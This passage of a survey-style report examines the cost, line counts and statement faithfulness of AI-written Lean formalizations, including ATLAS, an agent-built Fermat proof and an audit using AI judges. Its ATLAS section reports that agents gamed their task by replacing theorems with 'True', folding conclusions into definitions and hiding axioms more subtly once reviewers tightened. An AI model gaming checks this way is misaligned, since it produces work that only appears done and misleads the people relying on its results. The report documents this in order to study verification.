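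The paper gives the cost in weighted tokens. An ordinary input token counts as 1, a token read from the cache as 0.1, a token stored there as 1.25 and an output token as 5. These weights follow typical prices, so multiplying the total by the price of an input token gives an approximate bill. At the $5 per million that the combinatorics project's figures imply for the previous version of the same model, ATLAS cost

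183,157 million × $5 per million ≈ $916,000

The books have about 4,090 pages, so this is $224 per page, or $321 per completed target. Both numbers are close to those for the combinatorics textbook, but the averages hide enormous differences between books:

| Text | Pages | Targets completed | Estimated cost | Cost per page | Cost per completed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis | 176 | 68 of 72 | $2,800 | $16 | $41 |
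| Real analysis | 92 | 175 of 177 | $2,900 | $32 | $17 |
| High-dimensional statistics | 131 | 65 of 73 | $4,900 | $37 | $75 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 49 | 37 of 39 | $7,200 | $147 | $195 |
| Number theory | 318 | 460 of 576 | $77,000 | $243 | $168 |
| Algebraic geometry | 63 | 112 of 186 | $38,000 | $605 | $341 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 161 | 74 of 185 | $227,000 | $1,409 | $3,066 |

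The agents used a quarter of all the tokens on the notes on Lie groups, which accounted for less than 3% of the completed targets. The likely reason is missing background, which also kept Bernstein from formalizing two of his papers. Mathlib already contains much of basic real analysis, and the agents needed only about 2,200 lines for that course. They wrote more than 50,000 lines for Lie groups and completed only 40% of the targets.

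The average would have been higher if the team had finished every book. The team stopped work on a book when each new success began to require exponentially more computing, and moved the resources to other books. The remaining 29% of the targets would therefore probably cost far more than $321 each with the same system.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a large body of earlier research. In August 2026, Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents used about six billion output tokens from an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

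Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated ones, come from these attempts.

The successful run used Prove2Me, an online platform that Chen and colleagues had developed for people and AI agents. The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs and never changes a published statement. An agent can import an unproved statement and use it in another proof. When someone later proves the statement, the platform automatically marks every theorem that was waiting for it as proved.

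This design removes much of the work of merging. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof can require recompiling every file that depends on it, even if the theorem's statement stays the same. On Prove2Me, a new proof doesn't affect any other file. The platform also stores the shared graph, so an agent with no memory of earlier work can find an open task. It keeps a plain-language description of each theorem so agents can search for results to reuse. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where the platform's developers work, says that agents in the earlier attempts had duplicated one another's work.

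The successful run used Prove2Me, but it also had a new program for directing the agents and could draw on what the failed attempts had produced. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* nevertheless calls Prove2Me the only variable. Nobody has published a controlled comparison. Tianyi Peng, who led the platform's development, also works at Anthropic, so neither organization is a disinterested judge.

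Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that AI agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day of the run and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove it.

The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They expected another step to take weeks but completed it in 2 hours and 16 minutes, because one agent had already proved the hard part in another form. They also underestimated some work. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that it needed a theorem for which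 the project had allowed months.

People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. They occasionally told the agents what to work on next.

### What did the Fermat proof cost?

Anthropic has not published a cost. The Next Web multiplied the output tokens by the list price of Fable 5.1:

6 billion × $50 per million = $300,000

This is only an illustration, because nobody sold the internal model at that price, and running a model costs its owner less than the list price.

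The calculation also leaves out input tokens. For the combinatorics textbook, output accounted for only $14,000 of the $100,000 cost, or about a seventh. If the same ratio held for the Fermat run, its total at list prices would be about $2.1 million. The true ratio could be quite different, since it depends on how long the agents' conversations were and how often they used cached text, but the $300,000 for output is probably less than half of the list-price total.

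Kevin Buzzard leads a five-year, £1 million project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem. He has wondered publicly whether Anthropic spent more. Anthropic's output tokens alone cost much less than £1 million, but the list-price total including input tokens could well be higher.

The £1 million grant and the Fermat run's tokens are also not directly comparable, because the two projects had different goals and Claude's drew on the human one. Buzzard's grant pays for more than a verified theorem, since it commits him to adding foundational number theory to Mathlib and creating a document that lets people explore the proof. Claude's code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. In *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) describes the goal as teaching Lean a modern proof, while Claude followed an account from the 1990s. Claude's agents also followed the human project's blueprint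 for the opening step and adapted 106 files from that project and one other.

### Partly automatic projects

Some well-known results combined human and AI work. Gloeckle and colleagues describe how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem. After human experts had set up the project and done the early work, Gauss also finished formalizing the proofs that certain arrangements of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions are the densest possible. It turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines, but the company did not disclose how much computing this took. A cost per page would also have to include the experts' time, for which there is no published figure either.

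### Small teams with subscriptions

In the summer of 2026, users of Prove2Me completed several projects with ordinary consumer subscriptions. Chen and colleagues price each subscription at $200 per contributor:

| Source | Lines | Agents | Days | Subscription cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem, from lecture notes | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
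| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

Formalizing the 56-page matrix completion paper cost about $11 per page. Formalizing the Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem, a result in complexity theory that takes up about three pages of lecture notes, cost $133 per page. Short informal proofs about machines remain expensive to formalize per page, even when AI systems write the formal version.

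Anthropic reports a similar experiment. Its researchers used three personal subscriptions to run agents that formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### Research papers in the autumn of 2026

By November 2026, people were formalizing whole research papers in batches. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) ran a multi-agent system using GPT-5.6-Terra on 20 mathematical optimization papers totaling 411 pages. The system produced a complete Lean project for each paper, but experts later had to correct 21 of the 494 formalized items.

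The system used 2.2 billion tokens, an average of 5.4 million per page. Within the batch, usage ranged from 1.2 million to 11.5 million tokens per page. The combinatorics project used about 167 million per page, 31 times the system's average. Bai and colleagues give no dollar cost, but at a flat $5 per million tokens their system's average would be $27 per page. The comparison with the combinatorics project somewhat favors their system, because they first used AI to formalize part of a textbook that supplied much of the background, and the total excludes those tokens. It also excludes the tokens spent shortening and tidying the finished proofs.

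For single theorems, the cost is a few dollars. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, tested systems on 771 theorems and proofs with no public Lean version. Their own model cost $0.32 per attempt, and within four attempts it produced a correct formalization for 37% of the theorems. Used as an assistant to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it cost $1.55 per attempt and succeeded for 80%. If every theorem takes all four attempts, the cost per success is

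4 × $1.55 ÷ 0.80 ≈ $7.80

With the cheaper system, the cost is about $3.50, but the system fails on most of the theorems, which someone still has to formalize another way. Jana and colleagues consider the Fermat run too expensive for typical academic budgets.

Formalizing an ordinary paper may no longer require special software. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write that when they began in February and March 2026, they had to design their own procedures for the AI to follow. By November this was largely unnecessary. Their guide provides basic prompts for papers that are under 150 pages and need no background beyond Mathlib. Taylor's post introducing these methods, *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use them. Both sources give advice based on experience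 and don't report success rates.

AI companies were working on a larger scale. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### Dollars per line and dollars per page

Urban's topology formalization and the combinatorics textbook each have 130,000 new lines, but the first cost about $100 and the second about $100,000, or about 0.08 cents and 77 cents per line. Much of this thousandfold difference may come from comparing a flat subscription with per-token prices. But the cost per line also varied by a factor of 29 within ATLAS, where the system and the prices were the same, from 15 cents for high-dimensional statistics to $4.49 for Lie groups.

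| Project | How the cost was calculated | Cost per line | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, Urban | Subscription | $0.0008 | Probably under $5 |
| Matrix completion, Prove2Me | Subscriptions | $0.007 | $11 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann, Prove2Me | Subscriptions | $0.007 | $133 |
| Combinatorics textbook | Price per token, estimated | $0.77 | $200 |
| ATLAS, 71% complete | Price per token, estimated | $1.89 | $224 |
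| Fermat's Last Theorem | List price, output only | $0.02 | — |

Urban's cost per page is uncertain because the two weeks covered only part of the 241-page text, but it was under $5 if they covered at least 20 pages. The Fermat proof has no useful page count because the agents had to formalize earlier research that Wiles could cite, as well as the 129 pages of the 1995 proof. Dividing $300,000 by those 129 pages alone gives about $2,300 per page. Buzzard puts the literature behind the proof at thousands of pages. If it was 3,000, the output cost $100 per page.

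Cost per page varied by a factor of 90 in ATLAS, even more than cost per line. Its advantage is that it measures cost against the mathematics someone wants to formalize, so a system can't lower it by writing needlessly long proofs, as it can with cost per line.

### Is $200 per page cheap?

How much cheaper the AI system is than a person depends on how fast the person is assumed to work. At $100,000 a year in salary and overheads, and 46 working weeks a year, a week of professional work costs about $2,170. Under the old rule of one week per page, the combinatorics textbook would have cost over $1 million, 11 times as much as with the AI system. At Avigad and Harrison's rate of one to two ideal days per page, a person would cost $435 to $870 per page, still two to four times as much as the AI system.

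Hales's 2008 figure was $150 per page, less than the AI system's $200, but he assumed a wage of $3.75 an hour, and inflation narrows the gap. At his rate, the AI system would have saved no money on this book. It would still have saved years of work, since the agents took a week and one person formalizing a page a week would need almost 11 years for the 500 pages.

At $200 per page, formalizing Wiedijk's 4,800-page undergraduate curriculum would cost $960,000. The 140 person-years he estimated for the work would cost $14 million at the professional rate. Gloeckle and colleagues think that covering the background for most modern research would require formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks, which would cost $100 million to $1 billion at $100,000 each. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort of this kind, but warns that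 a rushed one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### What the figures leave out

The published costs omit different things, so even two costs per page may not be comparable.

The figures include only some of the failed work. The $100,000 for the combinatorics textbook covers agents that crashed during the run, but not the team's earlier experiments with a simpler system. The six billion tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem appear to cover only the successful run.

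None of the figures includes the pay of the people who built the systems. The combinatorics paper has seven authors. If each had spent just one month on the project, their time would have cost about $58,000 at the professional rate, more than half the price of the tokens. Other teams can reuse the software, so this cost per page should fall with each new book. Gloeckle and colleagues have made their software public.

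A subscription probably costs users less than buying the same tokens at list prices. At $25 per million, $100 buys 4 million output tokens, or about 31 for each of Urban's 130,000 lines. The combinatorics agents used about 4,300 output tokens per line, and the Fermat agents about 460. Urban's models may have had lower list prices, and his simple loop may have wasted fewer tokens, but 31 tokens per line would allow for few failed attempts. If AI companies raised subscription prices or tightened usage limits, projects like his would become more expensive even if the technology stayed the same.

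Human review can cost as much as the AI. Four experts each examined ten of the 20 optimization papers, so two people checked every paper. Bai and colleagues don't report how long this took. If each review took one day, the 40 days would cost about $17,400, or $42 per page, compared with the illustrative $27 per page for tokens.

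## How long are AI-written formal proofs, and who pays for the length?

Mathlib's contributors took nine years to write about 2.3 million lines. By late June 2026, an OpenAI model had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, and in August Claude agents wrote 13 million for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A million lines no longer take years to write, but someone still has to compile them, keep them working and decide whether they belong in a library.

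How long a project takes now depends partly on how many agents run at once. In *FormaTheoria*, AI agents formalized part of the classification of finite simple groups. Proving one theorem took 51.4 hours with agents working one at a time and 12.3 hours with up to ten in parallel, though the parallel run used 46% more tokens.

### Lines per page

| Formal text | Written by | Lines | Informal pages | Lines per page |
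|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question of Grothendieck | AI | 1,076 | 12 | 90 |
| Combinatorics textbook | AI | 130,000 | 500 | 260 |
| Odd order theorem in Rocq, with libraries | People | 150,000 | 255 | 590 |
| Odd order theorem in Lean, without Mathlib | AI | 626,000 | 255 | 2,500 |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions | AI, after early work by people | 200,000 | 40 | 5,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million | 129 | 101,000 |
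| Unit-distance counterexample | AI | 1.2 million | 4 | 300,000 |

AI-written proofs are not always long. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard describes the case in the first row. An OpenAI model found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck in algebraic geometry, and a Claude model formalized the 12-page argument within four hours. Mathlib already had every definition needed for the statement.

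The formal version of the combinatorics textbook also drew on Mathlib, and it has fewer lines per page than the human-written odd order proof. But the odd order figure includes the general libraries that Gonthier's team built. Without them, the proof takes about 40,000 lines, or 160 per page.

The last two rows are misleading because the page counts leave out earlier research that the formal proofs also cover. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's phrase in Xena's *FLT* (2026) is "thousands of pages of the literature". If that again means 3,000, the ratio is

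13,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 4,300 lines per page

The ratio would be 6,500 for 2,000 pages and 1,300 for 10,000. Even the lowest ratio is more than twice that of the human-written odd order proof.

Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The short version of the disproof, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, is about four pages long, but it depends on a deep theorem of number theory whose own proof is more than 100 pages long.

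Two teams formalized the counterexample. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof that assumed the deep theorem. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced the 1.2-million-line proof, which assumes only the axioms of mathematics. If we also count the 100 pages, the ratio falls from 300,000 to at most 11,500 lines per page.

### How well does page count predict length?

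*FormaTheoria* gives page and line counts for 46 sections of two books on finite groups, one by Bender and Glauberman and the other by Peterfalvi. The correlation between pages and new lines is 0.47, so a linear fit on page count accounts for only about 22% of the variation in line count (0.47² ≈ 0.22). Five of the sections are eight pages long, and their formal versions have 174, 4,009, 11,952, 25,513 and 73,314 lines.

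Within each book the prediction is better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.74. But Peterfalvi's book needed 3,557 lines per page, compared with 1,452 for Bender and Glauberman's. Writing style may explain part of this gap. Bender and Glauberman usually state each result together with its hypotheses, while Peterfalvi often relies on choices made much earlier. For example, one result on page 84 concerns a subgroup he selected on page 75. The agents' first translation left out that subgroup's properties, and the agents could not prove the result until they added them.

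When the count also includes the parts of Mathlib that each section depends on, the correlation with pages falls to 0.12. Two one-page sections of Peterfalvi's book differ more than twentyfold on this count, almost entirely because of the library:

| One-page section | New lines | Mathlib lines used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part II, section 1.2 | 5,654 | 97,918 | 103,572 |
| Part II, section 4.1 | 2,743 | 2,291 | 5,034 |

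The agents wrote only about twice as much for the first section as for the second.

### One theorem, two formal proofs

The odd order theorem allows a closer comparison between human and AI writing, because both teams worked from the same two books. The human-written Rocq proof has 40,549 lines and the AI-written Lean proof has 626,021, about 15 times as many. The Lean version is longer in 30 of the 31 sections that can be compared.

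Part of the difference comes from what each count includes. The Rocq proof imports libraries that Gonthier's team developed largely for this theorem, and its proof language is designed to be concise. Counting all 150,000 lines on the Rocq side lowers the ratio to about 4. That comparison favors the Lean version because it still leaves out everything imported from Mathlib.

The agents formalized the odd order theorem and several further results in about seven months, and produced much more text than the human project, which took six years.

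### Where the extra lines come from

Most of the length comes from the number of small lemmas. According to Anthropic, the Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas local to individual proof files, or about 18 lemmas per theorem. Excluding boilerplate (repetitive text generated by a program), each theorem or lemma averages about 19 lines. The boilerplate adds 2.5 million lines, almost a fifth of the total.

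Local lemmas make duplication more likely. An agent that needs a fact proved in another agent's file may not find it, and proving it again can be easier than moving it somewhere both can use. The duplicate definitions in the combinatorics textbook arose in a similar way.

Other lines connect one part of a proof to another. In two of the longest sections of Peterfalvi's book, the agents bundled the hypotheses into packages, then wrote lemmas to extract each hypothesis and to convert one package into another. Most of these lemmas add no mathematics. One of the two sections is 35 times as long in Lean as in Rocq, the largest ratio in the comparison.

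More than 10% of the lines in *FormaTheoria* do not contribute to either of the project's two main targets, the odd order theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, although some of these lines prove other results.

Proving only special cases makes a proof shorter but less reusable. The Fermat agents proved the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases they needed. Their main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier human-led formalization covers the smaller ones. Anyone who needs one of these theorems in general would have to extend the agents' work or start again.

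### Compiling and updating

Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof on a machine with 96 processor cores, and compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The proof has about six times as many lines, so each line took more than three times as long on average. Moving between files could be slow even with 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic gave him access to the machine and supplied web pages that made the proof easier to browse. A reader without such help would have to pay for the computing.

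Long compile times also slow down the agents, which compile repeatedly while they look for a proof. A full rebuild of *FormaTheoria* takes more than 30 minutes, and some single files take several minutes.

The Fermat proof will also need updates if people want to build on it. If a new version of Lean or Mathlib broke 1% of the proof's theorems and lemmas, it would take about 5,600 repairs to fix them, with slow recompilation to check the repairs.

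AI agents may be able to do this work. Claude agents maintain AINTLIB, a number theory library, and update all its projects to the latest version of Mathlib every day. They also clean up results, generalize them and split them into smaller pieces. The cost of doing this for a text of 13 million lines isn't yet clear.

Repairs are harder in sections that draw on many other parts of a text. When the *FormaTheoria* agents found that two formalized results did not fit together, a repairing agent changed one or both while all the other agents waited. In the sections where this happened, the repairing agent modified 284 of 10,417 theorems and definitions. Of those 284, 192 were in the two sections of the first part of Peterfalvi's book that referred most often to results elsewhere.

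The obstacles to upkeep may be organizational rather than technical. In a February 2026 discussion on the community's chat server, Lean Zulip (2026), Buzzard asked what would become of a huge AI-written library if there were always enough money to run the AI tools. Bryan Wang replied that if it collapsed, it would probably be because AI companies did not want to work together. Each might end up with a private copy, and they would then pay for much of the same maintenance several times over.

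### Mathlib's shortage of reviewers

If a proof were added to Mathlib, the library's maintainers could look after it, but they have little time to spare. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Mathlib had about 3,000 open pull requests (proposed changes), with more than 600 in the active review queue. According to the article, Buzzard, a maintainer, explained that Mathlib did not accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers were also reluctant to take on AI-written code because most such submissions were poor.

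The Fermat proof is too long for this process. Mathlib has grown by about 256,000 lines a year on average. At that rate, reviewers would need about 50 years to add 13 million lines, even if they accepted nothing else.

Software could take over some of the reviewing. Morrison (2026) pointed Lean users to *botbaki*, a tool for AI reviews of proposed changes to Mathlib. On Lean Zulip (2025), the contributor Yaël Dillies said that automatic cleanup would be a huge timesaver because reviewing style took so much time.

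Another proposal is to send AI-written proofs to a separate library. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, describes a plan by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for one called "merely true". Its only requirement would be that the results are true, so it would accept duplicated, overly specific and undocumented code. This would reduce the work for Mathlib's reviewers, but users would have to search a much less organized collection.

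### Does anyone need to read the proof?

One reply to these complaints is that length hardly matters, because the kernel checks the proof and nobody has to read it. Buzzard, for example, took less than five minutes to compile the file for the Grothendieck counterexample and confirm that it proved the right statement. He also scanned the 1,076 lines for harmful commands, since a Lean file can run other programs on the reader's computer. For the 1.2 million lines of the unit-distance proof, he ran the code in an isolated environment instead.

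The reply is strongest when people doubt the result. Avigad and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The informal proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof has left little doubt that the result is correct. Such formal proofs are useful even if nobody reads them. However, Buzzard warns in Xena that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it.

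One more confirmation of a theorem that mathematicians already accept is worth little. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right. Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, argue that formalizing such a theorem is valuable only if people can use the result, for example to find generalizations or connections to other fields. They think the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value".

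Buzzard was more positive in a comment for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, saying that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". The two judgments are compatible. The Fermat agents built thousands of theorems on one another's work, which shows that AI systems can use such text, but not that mathematicians will want to.

### Can AI shorten its own proofs?

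The sphere-packing project is the clearest test so far, and the result was discouraging. After Math, Inc. published its AI-written proof, the original team tried to clean up the code for the 8-dimensional case, but Avigad and colleagues report that this was more trouble than it was worth. The team discarded the code and wrote a better version, still with a lot of help from AI.

This suggests that replacing a bad formalization can take less work than repairing it. When generating a proof takes little effort, people can use the first version to confirm that the theorem holds, then discard it and write a shorter one for the library. They still have to choose good definitions for the second version.

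People are building tools to clean up AI-written proofs, but there is less evidence that these tools work on long proofs. AINTLIB's agents tidy code continuously, and Bai and colleagues included a shortening step in their system for research papers. *FormaTheoria*'s figures describe the text before cleanup, and the team lists better code quality as a goal for future work. The AI-written proof of the odd order theorem is at least four times as long as the human-written one, which suggests that AI-written proofs could be made much shorter.

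### What the de Bruijn factor still measures

For machine-written text, the de Bruijn factor is no longer a useful estimate of human work, but it still roughly indicates how much text someone has to compile and maintain. It also helps in comparing two formalizations of the same source, where a much higher factor is a sign of duplication or poor organization.

The section counts in *FormaTheoria* also allow a rough test of de Bruijn's original claim that the factor stays constant through a book. The table gives the average number of lines per page for the earlier and later halves of each book. It covers only the first part of Peterfalvi's book, because the human team did not need the second.

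| Sections | Pages | Human-written Rocq | AI-written Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Glauberman, 1–8 | 63 | 126 | 1,096 |
| Bender and Glauberman, 9–16 | 71 | 163 | 1,777 |
| Peterfalvi, 1–7 | 37 | 223 | 2,766 |
| Peterfalvi, 8–14 | 49 | 216 | 5,457 |

In Peterfalvi's book, the human-written ratio hardly changes, as de Bruijn would have expected, while the AI-written ratio doubles. In the other book, the AI-written ratio rises by 62% and the human-written ratio by 29%. The code that connects different sections is a likely cause, since later sections draw on more of the earlier ones.

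These are raw line counts from one AI project, and cleanup may reduce the growth. But if the ratio keeps rising as AI systems formalize more advanced mathematics, the text will take more time to compile and more work to maintain with each new layer. It would help anyone planning to build on an AI-written library to check both the average ratio and how it changes from early to later chapters.

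## What must people still check after the computer has accepted a proof?

After the kernel accepts a proof, a reader still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the author intended, because the kernel never receives the informal text.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A lecture from Adam Mickiewicz University, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives an example that looks like this with the names changed and the hypotheses reordered:

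```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (h4 : p = 4) (hprime : p.Prime) : Odd p := by
  subst h4
  norm_num at hprime
```

The name suggests a theorem about primes, but the hypotheses are that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number satisfies both. The tactic `subst` replaces p with 4, so the other hypothesis becomes "4 is prime". Then `norm_num` proves this false, and anything follows from a false hypothesis. Lean would just as readily accept a proof that p is even. A faithful statement would replace the hypothesis p = 4 with 2 < p.

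A wrong definition can do the same damage even when the theorem looks correct. In a 2023 discussion on Lean Zulip, Jireh Loreaux wrote a toy version of Fermat's Last Theorem, with an extra instruction near the top of the file that makes every power equal to 1. The claim xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ then means 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which is easy to prove. Loreaux joked about hiding the instruction in one of 500 files.

This has also happened by accident. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, recall an early Isabelle formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers. No number met its definition of "prime", so the theorem was vacuously true.

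Some traps come from the library's conventions. Mathlib defines x/0 to be 0 so that division always gives an answer. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, because x = 0 does. The convention is harmless as long as authors exclude zero where it matters.

Formalizers guard against these errors by testing their definitions on easy cases, much as programmers test software. Trying to prove that 2 and 3 are prime and 4 is not would have exposed the error in the Isabelle definition. Finding one object that satisfies all the hypotheses of a theorem shows that the theorem applies to something. But these tests only catch the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

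### The June 2026 audit

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) checked three AI-written projects for unfaithful statements. One was their own formalization of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject largely missing from Mathlib. The others were Gloeckle and colleagues' formalization of a combinatorics textbook and the output of Wang and colleagues' M2F system.

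They used AI models as judges, in two ways. In the direct test, a DeepSeek model read the informal statement and the Lean statement, without the proof, and answered two questions:

- Does the Lean statement imply the informal one?
- Does the informal statement imply the Lean one?

If the Lean statement and the informal statement implied each other, the Lean statement counted as faithful. If the Lean statement implied the informal one but not the reverse, it counted as stronger, which is acceptable. If it did not imply the informal one, it usually counted as different.

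In the round-trip test, a model given only the Lean text translated it back into ordinary language. An OpenAI model then compared this translation with the original.

The last column of the table is calculated from the audit's figures. It shows how often the two tests would agree if each rejected the same share of statements but chose them at random.

| Project | Statements in direct test | Different, direct | Different, round trip | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
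|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 95 | 42% | 40% | 73% | 52% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% | 75% | 62% |
| Combinatorics | 1,438 | 18% | 19% | 78% | 70% |

The two tests rejected nearly the same number of statements, which Meek and colleagues see as a sign that the rates aren't an artifact of one judge. But the tests often rejected different statements, and in the combinatorics project they agreed only a little more often than chance would predict. The figures imply that about 27% of the statements in numerical analysis, 13% in M2F and 8% in combinatorics failed both tests. These are safer estimates of the clear failures, though they still rely on AI judgments.

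The M2F figure also differs from the others because it mostly measures how well the system's code matched its own comments. For 1,834 of the 1,864 statements, the informal version was a comment that M2F had written, and the other 30 came from a textbook.

For the numerical analysis textbook, two of the auditors checked 20 of the direct judge's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. If 80% of all the rejections were right, the share of unfaithful statements would be about 34% instead of 42%, but ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

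In both disputed cases, the judge misunderstood a Mathlib convention. For example, the textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and users then state that such a constant exists. The judge mistook the input for an extra assumption.

In some of the confirmed errors, the formal statement was incomplete. For example, one textbook definition introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defined only one. Other formal statements added hypotheses that the textbook doesn't require, such as a bound on the size of a matrix. In one case, the textbook stated a result for n × n matrices of every size, but the agent proved it only for n = 1 to n = 7, as seven separate theorems.

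Counting only what compiles would miss these problems. The system produced Lean statements for 96 of the numerical analysis textbook's 175 results (55%), but the direct judge accepted only 55 of the 95 it examined, or 31% of the book's results. In the combinatorics project, the judge rejected 18% of the statements, even though the project contained no extra axioms and used `sorry` placeholders only for exercises.

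Meek and colleagues suggest that the rate was highest in numerical analysis because Mathlib covers so little of it. That is plausible, since an agent without the right definitions has to invent them. But the projects also used different systems, and the auditors matched formal to informal statements differently in each project, so we can't isolate the library's effect by comparing them.

### How ATLAS grades faithfulness

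The 71.3% success rate for ATLAS also depends on AI judges. After the code compiles, an agent finds the Lean statement that corresponds to each target. Three judges then each score it from 0 to 5, and it passes only if every score is at least 3. Only one judge grades faithfulness. Another grades whether the proof does real mathematical work, and the third grades the quality of the code.

Rammal and colleagues added rules to make the judges strict. If a judge describes a discrepancy as "significant" or "notable", for example, the faithfulness score can't be higher than 2. The judges can also search a graph of everything a statement depends on. A program marks suspicious patterns in the graph, such as a proof that merely returns one of its own hypotheses.

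These precautions were necessary because the agents often found ways around the task. Some replaced a theorem with the statement `True`, or made the theorem's conclusion part of a definition so nothing remained to prove. Others proved that two vector spaces have the same dimension when the book required an explicit map between them. When reviewing agents became stricter, the agents hid axioms in subtler ways.

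There are still reasons to doubt the final score. The judges ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, as most of the agents that wrote the code, so both may make the same mistakes. The system also ran the same tests during the project and told agents to fix whatever failed. This improves the code, but it makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones these judges miss. A statement can also pass even if its proof relies on another target whose proof is incomplete.

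Professional mathematicians who knew Lean reviewed one of the 26 texts, a work on algebraic combinatorics in which 37 of 39 targets had passed. They approved most of it but judged two results unacceptable. Both relied on axioms that the agents had added. The reviewers concluded that "the hardest statements are not formalized faithfully". Rammal and colleagues say the review agrees with their automatic tests, but the reviewed text had an unusually high pass rate.

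One of those two results also had a faulty definition. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The Lean version left out "nonzero". If v = 0, both sides are 0 for every λ, so every number would count as an eigenvalue.

A formal statement may differ from the book's because the book is wrong. The book claims that certain numbers of absolute value 1 are roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of each equals 1, but (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample. The agents added the missing hypothesis that the number is an algebraic integer. A judge who compared only the two statements might reject this correction, so reviewers sometimes have to check the source for errors too.

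### Does the formal proof check the informal one?

Once the computer has accepted a proof, a faithful formal statement is enough to show that the theorem is true, but not that the proof in the paper is right. DeDeo and Duede argue that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it represents the theorem adequately and follows the steps of the informal argument.

They illustrate this with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to N and add 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, and the flawed proof wrongly infers from this that the result is prime. For N = 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. It follows only that the result has a prime factor larger than N. The theorem has a correct proof in Lean, but that doesn't make the flawed proof valid.

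Comparing the steps can take far more work than comparing the theorems. DeDeo and Duede counted the items in the paper on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and in its Lean formalization, and did the same for sphere packing in 8 dimensions:

| Result | Labeled statements in paper | Numbered formulas | Definitions in prose | Lean declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | 17 | 67 | 15–20 | At least 910 |
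| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | 12 | 65 | About 20 | About 1,362 |

They put the Freiman–Ruzsa ratio at ten or more. Their own figures give about 9 if every formula and definition counts, and 54 if only the labeled statements count. For sphere packing, the ratio is about 14 if every formula and definition counts.

The large number of declarations has some benefit for readers, because each one states exactly what it establishes. DeDeo and Duede point out that these statements are usually easier to read than the tactics between them. Human teams also tend to work from a blueprint that follows the paper. AI systems may combine library results in ways that no person would, and readers may then learn little about the original argument from the formal proof.

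### How much does a reader have to read?

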